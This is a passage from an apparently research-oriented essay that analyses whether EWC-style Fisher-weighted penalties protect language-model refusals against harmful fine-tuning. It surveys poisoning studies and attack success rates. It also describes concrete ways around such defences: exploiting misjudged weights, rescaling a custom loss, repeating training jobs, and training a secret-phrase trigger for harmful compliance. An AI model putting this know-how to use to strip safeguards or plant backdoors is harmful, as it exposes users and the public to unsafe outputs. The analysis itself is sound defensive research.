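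Most directions in a large model are close to harmless. On average, a random step of length $\eta$ spreads evenly over all $n$ directions, so it raises the divergence by only $\eta^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(F) / 2n$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. A step of the same length in the steepest direction raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. If a model has eight billion weights, a trace of 100 and a largest eigenvalue of 50, the steepest direction has half the total curvature, which is about the share that Guo and colleagues measured for refusals. A step in that direction then raises the divergence four billion times as much as a random step does on average.

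Springer and colleagues cite an earlier pruning experiment as evidence against treating fine-tuning as random. Removing a selected 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

For EWC, however, comparing steps of equal length is slightly misleading, because EWC doesn't limit length and, if the Fisher is accurate, it penalizes the steepest direction most. It is fairer to compare steps with equal penalties. With a perfect estimate, these would all do equal damage, so the choice of direction wouldn't matter. When the estimate has errors, some steps do more damage than others for the same penalty. Suppose a million weights all have a true curvature of 1, but the estimate wrongly scores 1,000 of them as zero. A random step is spread over all the weights, so its average damage is only 0.1% higher than its average penalty. A step confined to the 1,000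 misjudged weights does damage with no penalty. An importance estimate can therefore pass any test based on random noise and still provide almost no protection against an update that exploits its errors.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested models with seven to eight billion weights on safety, general knowledge, mathematics and coding while moving the weights in different directions. Along random directions, performance barely changed until it suddenly collapsed. They then searched for the direction that did the most damage over the same distance. Along that direction, all four abilities had already collapsed at the smallest distance they tried.

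They also prove a guarantee that holds in all directions, for a model that adds fresh random noise to its weights whenever it runs. Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 out of 1 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, which moves its seven billion weights a total distance of about 250. The theorem then guarantees a score above 0.5 after any fine-tuning that moves the weights less than 0.0038 in total, a distance about 65,000 times smaller. Safety usually survives real fine-tuning much better than the theorem guarantees, but a model's tolerance of random noise gives very little assurance that it will tolerate a change in a direction someone has picked.

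Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the weight changes from three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled them to the length of the random steps. The change from the developer's own further training behaved like a random direction. Training on Alpaca gave a narrower safe range. The direction produced by only ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed safety quickly but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. Chen and colleagues describe this as nearly the worst case, but "targeted" seems a better description, because their worst-case direction destroyed those abilities too. None of these runs used a weight penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how heavily EWC would have penalized the harmful direction.

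Training can achieve a lot in directions of low curvature. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that small image classifiers stopped improving when each step was confined to the few directions of highest curvature. When those directions were removed instead, the training loss fell just as it did in ordinary training. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same difference when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. Both studies measured curvature on the task being learned, not on an earlier task. Still, they make it hard to argue that penalizing only the steep directions leaves an update no useful direction to move in.

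### The noise test on Breakout

The original EWC paper contains a direct test of premise 3. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single Atari game and then added random noise to its weights while it played, drawing new noise at every time step and scoring ten full episodes. They plotted the results for Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, and say that other games gave the same pattern. They shaped the noise in three ways:

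- Uniform noise hit all the weights equally.
- Inverse-Fisher noise was larger for weights with low importance, to imitate the changes that EWC allows.
- Null-space noise affected only directions to which the Fisher assigned no importance at all.

The inverse-Fisher noise did less harm than uniform noise of the same magnitude. This supports the basic idea of EWC, since it shows that the Fisher diagonal contains information about which weights matter. But the null-space noise hurt the score as much as the inverse-Fisher noise did, although under the approximation it should have had no effect.

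Those two results probably match because both kinds of noise fell on much the same weights. The inverse-Fisher noise had a covariance of $(F + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ here is a small constant that prevents division by zero, so it was largest on weights with an importance of zero. It is more surprising that noise on those weights did any harm.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that they had been "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant", and thought this was probably the main limitation of their method. They also described the problem as underestimating the uncertainty of the parameters. This is confusing, because the Gaussian behind EWC has a *wide* spread for an unimportant weight, so if noise on that weight does harm, the Gaussian is too wide and overestimates the uncertainty. They blamed the problem on measuring the spread at a single point, which they called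 a significant weakness, and suggested that networks trained to represent uncertainty about every weight might do better.

The test doesn't show which of the possible causes is responsible. The noise may have been large enough to move the weights outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds, or the sampled game frames may have missed situations in which the weights mattered. The test also probably understates the risk, because the noise within the null space was random and the result is therefore an average over free directions, most of which may be harmless.

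### Dormant pathways

A weight can have zero importance, correctly measured, and still be able to undo the old behaviour. Take the earlier model whose refusal logit is 9.21, so that it refuses with probability 0.9999, and add a pathway with two weights, $u$ and $v$:

$$z = 9.21 + uv, \qquad u = v = 0 \text{ at the anchor.}$$

In a network, $u$ could be the weight leading into an unused unit and $v$ the weight leading out of it. Both weights are zero, so changing either one alone does nothing. The log-likelihood of every answer therefore has zero slope in both weights, and all four entries of their Fisher matrix are zero, as are all second derivatives of the KL divergence in $u$ and $v$. Using the full Fisher matrix instead of its diagonal would not help, nor would sampling more prompts.

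When $u = 4.3$ and $v = -4.3$, the logit falls to $9.21 - 18.49 = -9.28$, so the model refuses with probability 0.0001. The KL divergence is about 9.3, but the penalty is exactly zero. Near the anchor, the true divergence is about $0.00005\,(uv)^2$, a fourth-order term that no quadratic can represent.

The Hessian of the old loss does a little better than the Fisher here. Its mixed derivative is −0.0001, because a refusal probability of 0.9999 leaves a small amount of loss to remove. The predicted increase in the old loss for the change above is then 0.0018, still about 5,000 times too low.

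Gradient descent is slow to find this route. Suppose the new data train the model to comply, so that the new loss rises with the logit at a slope of about 1. The gradient in $u$ is then $v$, and the gradient in $v$ is $u$. Both are zero at the anchor, so training that starts exactly there never moves. The anchor is a saddle point, where the new loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

If the weights start slightly off the saddle, at $u = 0.001$ and $v = -0.001$, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 enlarges them by 0.1% per step. After 800 steps their magnitude is only 0.0022, so a short customer run would leave the pathway shut. Reducing the refusal probability to one half takes about 8,000 steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, enlarges steps when gradients are small, so with the same learning rate it would reach that point in about 3,000 steps,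 almost regardless of how small the starting values were. Anyone who can download the weights can also edit them directly, without training.

The problem can be serious even when the importance weights are not exactly zero. If the anchor is at $u = 0.1$ and $v = -0.1$, both weights are about 0.000001. Moving to 4.3 and −4.3 then adds a penalty of 0.000018 at $\lambda = 1$, so the damage per unit of penalty is about 500,000. Plain gradient descent also leaves this starting point faster, halving the refusal probability in only about 3,400 steps.

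One remedy is to add the same small stiffness $k$ to every weight, so that no direction is free. In this example, the extra penalty keeps the pathway closed only if $k$ is larger than the magnitude of the new loss's slope with respect to the logit, which is about 1. In the earlier two-weight example, an extra stiffness of 1 would have stopped the unimportant weight about halfway to its best value for the new task. A $k$ small enough to permit normal learning would keep the pathway closed if the new loss had a shallow slope, but not during training on compliant answers.

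LoRA starts in a similar position. Its two thin matrices must multiply to zero at initialization so that the adapted model matches the original. The standard method is to fill one with random numbers and the other with zeros. The random matrix then has no gradient, so a Fisher computed on the LoRA weights at initialization gives it zero importance. The zero matrix does have a gradient, so this point is not a saddle and training moves away from it immediately. Penalizing changes in the full weight matrix, rather than in its two factors, would avoid this particular gap.

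Nobody seems to have counted how many such pathways a safety-trained language model contains. The example shows that they can exist and that no estimate based on the Fisher information at the anchor would detect them.

### Inputs missing from the sample

The other source of false zeros is the data. In the first layer of an image classifier, the gradient for a weight is the brightness of its input pixel multiplied by an error signal from the unit it feeds. If the pixel is black in every sampled image, the gradient and the importance are both 0. SI also gives the weight zero importance, because it multiplies this gradient by the distance the weight moved. When a later image has that pixel lit, the weight affects the output, but training may already have changed it without penalty.

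Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, give an idea of how common such directions are. They trained a network with 4,810 weights on small images of digits and calculated how a slight change to each starting weight would alter the trained weights. Along roughly 3,000 directions, training left the change almost unaltered. They then moved the trained weights along each direction and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. Moving along these 3,000 directions had practically no effect on predictions for new digit images. The effect was much larger when the same images had inverted colours, and on images of random noise it was about as large as for any other direction.

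In an untrained network of the same design, Belrose and Scherlis found 597 directions with almost no influence on the predictions for digits, but only 65 with almost no influence on the predictions for noise. Those 65 are probably harmless, because their number exactly matches the number of independent directions that add the same amount to all ten digit scores (one for each of the 64 hidden units and one for the constant term), which never changes the probabilities on any input. The other 530 or so look harmless only because the inputs were digits.

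The network was tiny, and the apparently free directions might not matter for a new task with similar inputs. When Belrose and Scherlis restricted training on the digits to these directions, the network made no progress unless they included around 4,000 of the 4,810 directions. The danger comes from new data with unfamiliar kinds of input, since those are the inputs on which these directions have an effect.

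In a language model, the embeddings of tokens missing from the sample are a close equivalent of the black pixels. Llama-3.1-8B stores its input embeddings in a table with 128,256 rows, one per token, of 4,096 numbers each. A row gets no gradient unless its token appears in the sample. If a provider measures importance on 100 prompts and answers totaling 10,000 tokens, at least 118,000 rows, holding more than 480 million weights, will have an importance of zero. Most of the model's other weights are used for every token, so their importance is rarely exactly zero. The estimate may still greatly understate how much those weights matter for requests unlike the sampled ones, such as harmful requests in another language.

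A provider could estimate importance on a wider sample of inputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues mention an older method by French and Chater that used random inputs to map the old task's loss. The results on noise images suggest that random inputs would leave few directions free. But the penalty would then also preserve the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody will send, leaving fewer free directions for learning the new task.

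### Poisoned data

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) studied what can happen when later data contain something that the first task's data did not. They trained networks on five versions of MNIST in turn, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. The first task's data were clean, but in each later task they poisoned 1% of the training data with images that carried a faint mark and a wrong label. After the fifth task, they tested the networks on first-task images with the same mark.

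Accuracy on these images fell from 88% to 10% under EWC and from 88% to 11% under SI. A network that gives every marked image the same label scores 10%, because that label is correct for only one of the ten digits. Accuracy on the other four tasks, which Umer and Polikar tested without the mark, hardly changed.

The mark covered pixels near the border that are normally black. Weights fed by those pixels would have had zero gradient during the first task, and so zero importance under both EWC and SI. The penalty would therefore not have resisted later training that linked the mark to the wrong label. This explanation is an inference from the formulas. Umer and Polikar instead emphasise that EWC and SI retain false information as well as they retain true information. Both explanations may be right, because once a later task includes marked images, the same weights gain importance and the penalty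 begins to protect the false association.

Three details limit what we can conclude about EWC in particular from the experiment. First, the attack did not target unmarked first-task images. In the forerunner to this study, *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020), EWC's accuracy on such images was 98.0% with poisoning and 97.8% without it, so the network had not forgotten the task in the ordinary sense. Second, generative replay, which trains on synthetic images of the old tasks, failed too. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 12%, although in that case the poisoned data included marked images from the first task. Third, Umer and Polikar did not try a uniform penalty, which would have penalised changes to the border weights. Most likely, preserving behaviour on ordinary inputs leaves behaviour on unusual inputs open to change, and zero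 importance is one way this happens.

Later studies also damaged performance on ordinary images. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, altered the training images of the last of five shuffled-pixel MNIST tasks but left the labels unchanged. They compared random noise with noise of the same maximum size optimised to damage the first task. Under EWC, first-task accuracy was 90% after clean training, 87% with random noise and 60% with optimised noise. For SI, the figures were 91%, 92% and 52%. A network with no penalty kept 81% after clean training, so the optimised noise more than cancelled the benefit of both methods.

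Performance on the new task still reached about 96%, so a developer who had discarded the old data would have seen nothing wrong. However, Han and colleagues gave the attacker all the earlier training data. The effect was much smaller on a second benchmark, where EWC retained little of the first task even after clean training.

In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) removed that advantage. Their attacker has the current model and the new task's data, but doesn't have the old data or know which method the developer uses. They trained a larger network on sequences of photograph classification tasks and poisoned the last task in each. The table gives their results for EWC at the stronger of two noise levels. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on the earlier tasks, in percentage points.

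| Image set | Forgetting, clean data | Forgetting, random noise | Forgetting, chosen noise | New-task accuracy, clean data (%) | New-task accuracy, chosen noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 68.3 | 25.5 |
| miniImageNet | 3.9 | 14.6 | 34.4 | 56.8 | 22.5 |
| tinyImageNet | 0.4 | 7.3 | 25.9 | 53.0 | 16.2 |

The chosen noise caused more forgetting than random noise in 14 of 15 comparisons at this level, which covered five penalty methods and three image sets. The noise was easy to notice because accuracy on the new task collapsed. A version designed to preserve that accuracy still caused 24.7 points of forgetting on CIFAR-100, but new-task accuracy was only 42.2%.

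Abbasi and colleagues also found that strengthening EWC's penalty on CIFAR-100 reduced forgetting only marginally and made the network considerably worse overall. This would be expected if the forgetting came from changes to weights with almost no estimated importance, because their penalty stays near zero even when multiplied by a larger number. But CIFAR-100's photographs have no permanently black border to produce such weights, and Abbasi and colleagues did not record which weights moved. The same result could also have come from coordinated changes that the diagonal approximation penalizes too little, or from movement beyond the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

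## A training objective that opposes the protected behaviour

Even if a penalty matched the old task's loss exactly, at any distance and in every direction, the old behaviour could still disappear when the new task rewards the opposite behaviour. Premise 5 excludes this case.

### When two tasks can share a solution

EWC relies on the network having enough spare weights that some setting of them solves both tasks. In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) explicitly assume that at least one setting of the weights is best for every task. They point out that without such a setting, no method can learn the tasks in sequence without forgetting. If one exists, minimising any sum of the losses with positive coefficients leads to the shared solutions. So the strength $\lambda$ has no effect on which solutions are best when the tasks are compatible and the penalty is exact,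 but when the tasks conflict, it determines which task's performance suffers.

The shuffled-pixel digit tasks plausibly meet the assumption, because no image needs two different labels. With enough spare weights, the network can process each version of the images separately.

Suppose safety training taught a model to refuse a certain request, and the new data pair the same request with a compliant answer. If the model refuses with probability $p$, the old loss on this request is $-\log p$ and the new loss is $-\log(1-p)$. The two losses can't both be close to zero, because the old one is only when $p$ is close to 1 and the new one only when $p$ is close to 0. Their sum is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it is still 1.39. Spare weights can't lower this minimum, because a model of any size has only one refusal probability for a given prompt.

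Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, trained simulated electrical circuits that learn by adjusting their conductances on two directly opposed tasks. In the first task, the output voltage had to be 1 when only the first input was on and 0 when only the second was on. The second task swapped these targets. With 3,000 training steps per task and no penalty, the first task's loss rose by about 0.78 in 40-node circuits and 0.79 in 320-node circuits, so the larger circuits forgot about as much as the smaller ones.

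Ibrahim also compared a uniform penalty with one that weights each conductance by its squared gradients, as EWC does. A uniform penalty of strength 10 cut forgetting from 0.257 to 0.036 but raised the new task's final loss from 0.192 to 0.456. The weighted penalty gave almost the same results, 0.036 and 0.458, at a strength of 1. Importance weights improved the outcome for both tasks in the earlier two-weight example, but here they only changed how strong the penalty had to be to get the same result.

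This result follows largely from the physics of the circuits. The outputs for the two inputs always add up to 1, so both tasks depend on a single number, and improving performance on one worsens it on the other. The experiment therefore illustrates opposed tasks clearly but is weak evidence about large neural networks.

### The contest over one refusal

The earlier one-weight model, with its refusal logit of 9.21 and Fisher information of 0.0001, shows how strong the penalty would have to be. Training on compliance pulls the logit down with a slope equal to the current refusal probability, which starts at 0.9999, so the pull is at nearly full strength from the first step. Training settles at the logit $z$ where this pull balances that of the penalty:

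$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} = 0.0001\,\lambda\,(9.21 - z).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the solution is a logit of about −6.5, where the model refuses only 0.2% of the time. Keeping the refusal probability at 99% requires a $\lambda$ of roughly 2,100.

That strength applies to every other weight too. The last column of the table shows its effect on an unrelated weight with a Fisher value of 0.01. The customer's task loss has a curvature of 1 in this weight and is lowest at a distance of 1 from the weight's starting value, and the column gives how much of that distance the weight moves. The third column shows the results when the true KL divergence replaces the quadratic penalty on the refusal logit.

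| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Refusal probability, quadratic penalty | Refusal probability, true KL penalty | Movement of the unrelated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 11% | 99% | 50% |
| 400 | 39% | 99.7% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 99.9% | 9% |
| 2,100 | 99% | 99.9% | 5% |

At a penalty strength of 2,100, the unrelated weight has a stiffness of 21 and hardly moves. About 91% of the loss that moving it could have removed remains, so the penalty preserves the refusal by blocking ordinary learning.

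The KL column separates the conflict between the tasks from the error in the approximation. Even when the penalty measures the old behaviour exactly, a strength of 1 leaves the model refusing only half the time, because the two objectives are equally strong. Reaching 99% takes a strength of 100. The quadratic penalty needs a strength about 21 times higher because it underestimates how quickly the KL divergence grows as the model stops refusing. A better approximation would therefore greatly reduce the strength needed, but the weight chosen for an unrelated task would still be too low to reach 99%.

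Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a strength of 400 in their Atari experiments, which would leave the refusal probability here at 39%. The comparison is loose because the right $\lambda$ depends on the loss and on how the code computes the Fisher. But it suggests that 2,100 is not an absurd setting, although a penalty that strong causes problems through its effect on the other weights.

Language models can show a similar trade-off. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested LDIFS, a method that penalises changes in a model's internal features, on a safety-trained Llama model with eight billion weights. When half of the customer's examples were harmful and the rest were school mathematics, the harmful score was 14.7 with LDIFS and 71.3 with plain fine-tuning. But LDIFS also reduced accuracy on the mathematics from 39.3% to 16.4%, averaged over several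 proportions of harmful data. Accuracy with LDIFS was only 18.0% when none of the data was harmful, so honest customers would lose nearly as much accuracy. LDIFS is a different method from EWC, but Alssum and colleagues also measured a loss of usefulness under EWC.

### What one weight leaves out

In a real model, many weights affect each refusal, which could make EWC much less effective. If 1,000 weights, each with a Fisher value of 0.0001, contributed equally to the logit, the diagonal penalty would again be 1,000 times too small when they moved together. The penalty strength needed to keep refusal at 99% would rise from 2,100 to 2.1 million.

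Other omitted factors help EWC. Less confident refusals that share the same weights raise the Fisher values, which strengthens the penalty, and a customer's training run may end before the penalty balances the training objective's gradient.

A real model can also tell prompts apart, so if the harmful requests in the new data differ from those in the safety data, some setting of the weights may fit both datasets by complying with the new requests and refusing the safety ones. Premise 5 then technically holds, but a provider wants the model to refuse harmful requests that appear in neither dataset.

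Ham and colleagues trained the base model, before any safety training, on 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 customer examples together. With half of the customer examples harmful, the harmful score was only 15.7. The one-weight model with an exact old loss would have predicted a result much closer to an even split. Unlike EWC, this run had the real safety examples to train on, but it suggests that the conflict is milder in actual data than in the calculation. The figure of 2,100 is not a forecast for any real model.

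### When only a few examples are harmful

A poisoned upload usually contains far more useful examples than harmful ones. In the one-weight model, the pull towards compliance falls in proportion to the harmful share. If 10% of the examples are harmful, a strength of about 210 keeps refusal at 99%, and the unrelated weight covers 30% of its distance. If 1% are harmful, a strength of 21 is enough, and the unrelated weight covers about 82%. When the harmful share is small enough, a range of strengths can therefore protect the refusal and still let the model learn.

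The provider doesn't know what share of the training examples is harmful, however. A penalty strength chosen for a 1% share would leave the refusal probability at 22% if the true share were 10%. A weak penalty is unsafe even when harmful examples are rare. At $\lambda = 1$, a 1% share lowers the refusal probability to 11% if training runs to convergence.

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for the customer's task and for the safety data. This is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The similarity was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were, which is still far from exact opposition. The trend fits the idea that harmless tasks are roughly compatible with safety and harmful ones are not.

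Yi and colleagues conclude that the harmful gradient directly opposes the safety objective, but a similarity of −0.16 is far from −1. It is still not negligible, because two random directions among millions of weights would have a similarity very close to zero. Probably most of the gradient concerns the wording and content of the answers, and only a small part decides whether the model answers at all. The one-weight model includes only that small part.

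Ham and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on data that were half harmful. The model lost most of its refusals even though the average similarity between the two gradients was positive, at about 0.5. This study and the previous one used different models and measured similarity at different points in training, so their numbers may not be comparable. But a provider could not safely infer from a positive similarity that a customer's data were compatible with safety training.

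Another approach to mixed data is to reduce the influence of the harmful examples. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to examples in each training batch that appear harmful, based on what the safety-trained model has already learned. If this reduced the harmful examples' share of the loss from 10% to 0.1%, a penalty strength of about 2 would keep refusal at 99% in the one-weight model, and the unrelated weight could move almost freely. But the provider would again have to recognise harmful examples, which EWC was supposed to make unnecessary.

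Harmful data can also be compatible with the old task. A customer could train the model to comply with harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase. None of the safety examples contain the phrase, so one set of weights can satisfy both objectives. Similarly, the networks in the poisoning experiments kept recognising ordinary digits while mislabelling marked ones. EWC could preserve every refusal in the safety data and still allow the model to learn to comply when the phrase is present.

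### Who has to apply the penalty

The practical half of premise 5 depends on who runs the training. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can add the penalty to every job and choose its strength, the learning rate and the number of steps. A customer can then upload data that works against the penalty but can't turn it off.

The penalty is easier to defeat on a service like Tinker, where customers supply their own loss. If a customer multiplied that loss by 2,100, an added EWC penalty of strength 2,100 would have no more effect than a penalty of strength 1 with the original loss.

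Repeated training can also get around the penalty. Suppose the provider uses a penalty strength of 2,100 and the customer submits the same compliance data in several jobs, each starting from the model the previous job produced. If the provider moves the anchor to the new starting point each time but keeps the old importance weights, the refusal probability in the one-weight model falls to 99% after the first job, 73% after the second and 35% after the third. The provider therefore has to keep the original safety-trained anchor for as long as the customer keeps training. It also has to host the finished model, as Yi and colleagues assume, because a customer who receives the weights can continue training without the penalty.

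Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the EWC penalty when fine-tuning it, because the penalty is a term in the loss, not a property of the released weights. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, assume an attacker who holds the weights and chooses the learning rate and the optimiser. Such an attacker also chooses the loss, so EWC is at most a defence for fine-tuning services.

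Other methods change the weights before release to make later training harder. For example, Wang, Zhu and Wang train a model so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins its general abilities. Outside tests of such methods have been discouraging. Casper and colleagues report that the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested both withstood full-strength attacks and kept the model useful.

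## Tests of Fisher-weighted penalties on language-model safety

Alssum and colleagues tested how well EWC preserves refusals when a provider runs its customers' training and can apply the method exactly as designed. They safety-trained Meta's pretrained base model LLaMA2-7B, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three harmless tasks: solving 5,000 school mathematics problems, labelling 5,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative, or completing 10,000 Python programming exercises. Training ran for three epochs with a batch size of five, or 3,000 steps for each of the smaller datasets and 6,000 for the code. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three public sets of harmful requests, using Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to label the responses.

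### EWC on harmless data

The study compared EWC with plain fine-tuning and five other methods. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a distillation method, here penalises changes in the model's last internal state on the customer's own examples. Dark Experience Replay (DER) replays stored refusals along with the old model's raw scores. A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them only to correct the direction of each training step. Refresh Learning combines replay with an "unlearning" step that moves weights furthest where the Fisher information is low. MagMax is applied after training and keeps, for each weight, the larger of the two changes made by safety training and by the customer's task.

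| Method | ASR, mathematics (%) | Mathematics score (%) | ASR, reviews (%) | Review accuracy (%) | ASR, code (%) | Code score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
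| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

EWC lowered the ASR on all three tasks, so the penalty does protect refusals to some extent. But on mathematics the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. On code the ASR fell by about four fifths, but the model solved only 14 of the 164 test problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning. Some of the apparent safety on code may come from the penalty keeping the weights too close to their starting values for the model to learn the task or forget its refusals.

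The two results suggest opposite changes to the penalty strength $\lambda$. The mathematics score fell by only one point, or five problems out of 500, which suggests that the penalty could have been stronger there. On code, the penalty was already too strong. The main text of the study doesn't give the value of $\lambda$ or explain how the researchers chose it, so a better-tuned EWC might have done better on either task. If they used the same value for both tasks, the results show that a provider can't simply reuse the penalty strength from one customer's task on another's.

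Results on ordinary skills support the same conclusion. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a diagonal Laplace penalty, the same approximation as EWC, during LoRA training. In one set of validation runs, increasing the strength from 150 to 5,000 raised accuracy on the old skills from 64.4% to 66.0% but cut accuracy on the new task from 8.9% to 4.7%. In another set, a strength of 50,000, ten times higher, did not reduce accuracy on the new task, which was 39.9% with the penalty and 37.0% without it. A penalty therefore need not cause a large loss like the one on code, but a provider would have to find the right strength by trial, and testing its effect on safety requires harmful prompts.

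### Which numbers the penalty holds

LoRA complicates all such tests because it trains the entries of two thin matrices, while the model depends only on their product. Suppose each matrix is a single number. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same model, but a penalty anchored at the first pair, with an importance of 1 on each number, equals 0.625 at the second. An importance weight on one matrix is therefore meaningful only for particular values of the other.

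*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* describes how the penalty fails between tasks when used with LoRA. Its implementation merges the finished LoRA update into the full weights, creates new thin matrices for the next task, and applies the stored anchors and importance weights to them entry by entry. The penalty can still be computed, but it now protects newly initialised parameters that had no role in the old task. A provider would have the same problem if it did its safety training with LoRA, merged the result and gave each customer a new pair of matrices. Carrying the old penalty over correctly would require transforming both the anchors and the importance matrix, and one importance weight per parameter can't represent the transformed matrix.

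Penalising the product avoids this. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) combines EWC with LoRA, using Huszár's single penalty and writing the adapted matrix as the original plus the product $AB$. If the original matrix is the anchor, the displacement of each full weight is the matching entry of $AB$, and the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\, (AB)_{ij}^2.$$

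This takes more memory, since it needs an importance weight for every entry of the full matrix. Alssum and colleagues write their penalty over the model's parameters in general, and don't specify in the main text which of the two forms they used. Their figures for EWC could therefore reflect the choice of form as well as of $\lambda$.

### EWC left out of the poisoned test

In the second half of the study, Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of the customer's examples with harmful requests and compliant answers. They tested only DER, A-GEM and LwF, which had balanced safety and usefulness most consistently on harmless data, and dropped EWC. The study therefore does not measure EWC against an adversary, although its abstract describes continual learning approaches in general as outperforming standard fine-tuning. A later paper, *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), says that EWC and replay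 have been "successfully adapted to preserve safety alignment". That is a fair summary for replay, but it overstates the result for EWC, which had an ASR of 44.8% after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems.

There also seems to be no published test of EWC or SI on wholly harmful data. The one-weight calculation gives a reason to expect failure on such data at ordinary penalty strengths, but it is a poor substitute for the experiment, which would not be difficult to run.

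Of the methods that did face poisoned data, A-GEM lost the most ground at 10%. Its ASR rose from 0.9% to 16.6% on mathematics, from 1.6% to 15.0% on reviews and from 0.4% to 6.8% on code. Plain fine-tuning reached 76.7%, 78.3% and 86.9%, so A-GEM was still protecting most refusals. The method compares the customer's gradient $g$ with the gradient $s$ of the loss on stored safety examples. If they conflict, meaning that $g^\top s$ is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

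$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g^\top s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s.$$

Alssum and colleagues write that this formally ensures that the safety loss does not rise. That holds only to first order, since curvature can still raise the loss a little. A-GEM has no term that lowers the safety loss afterwards, so small increases can build up. With harmless data the conflicts are presumably rare or mild, which would explain why A-GEM did so well in the earlier test.

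The researchers also raised the share of harmful examples on the mathematics task for LwF and DER, keeping the total at 5,000. The table includes Lisa, an earlier defence that alternates between training on stored safety data and on the customer's data while penalising drift.

| Method | ASR, no harmful data (%) | ASR, 10% harmful (%) | ASR, 20% harmful (%) | ASR, 30% harmful (%) | Mathematics score at 30% (%) |
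|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 21.4 |
| LwF | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 | 19.6 |
| Lisa | 0.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 20.6 |

LwF's ASR jumps oddly from 2.7% to 55.6% when the share of harmful examples rises from 10% to 20%. LwF compares the old and new models on the customer's examples, so the harmful ones both train the model to comply and penalise it for departing from its old internal states. Doubling their number doubles both effects, so a simple balance between them wouldn't change. Alssum and colleagues point to earlier findings that distillation becomes hard to optimise when the new data are very unlike the data the old model learned from. That may be right, but it doesn't obviously predict such a sudden rise.

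A clerical error could also have produced the cliff. In the tables that cover all three tasks, LwF's ASR with 10% harmful data matches its ASR with harmless data to the decimal place on every task, and two of the three task scores match as well. It seems unlikely that 500 harmful examples changed so little. If somebody copied the harmless results into the poisoned table, LwF may already fail at 10%. Either way, the results at 20% and 30% show that holding a model's internal states steady on the customer's own data is not a reliable defence once enough of those data are harmful.

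### What replay supplies

With only 250 stored refusals, Dark Experience Replay (DER) kept the attack success rate below 5% on mathematics, even with 1,500 harmful examples in the training data. This is probably mainly because replay measures the old behaviour again at the current weights, whereas EWC measures it once, at the anchor weights, and extrapolates.

In the one-weight model, when the refusal probability has dropped from 0.9999 to 0.5, replaying the refusal with the ordinary loss pushes back with a slope of 0.5, compared with about 0.0009 for EWC with $\lambda = 1$. Replay therefore pushes roughly 540 times as hard at that point, and it doesn't require estimating an importance weight in advance.

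DER goes further than ordinary replay. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DER}} = L_B + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)} \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2,$$

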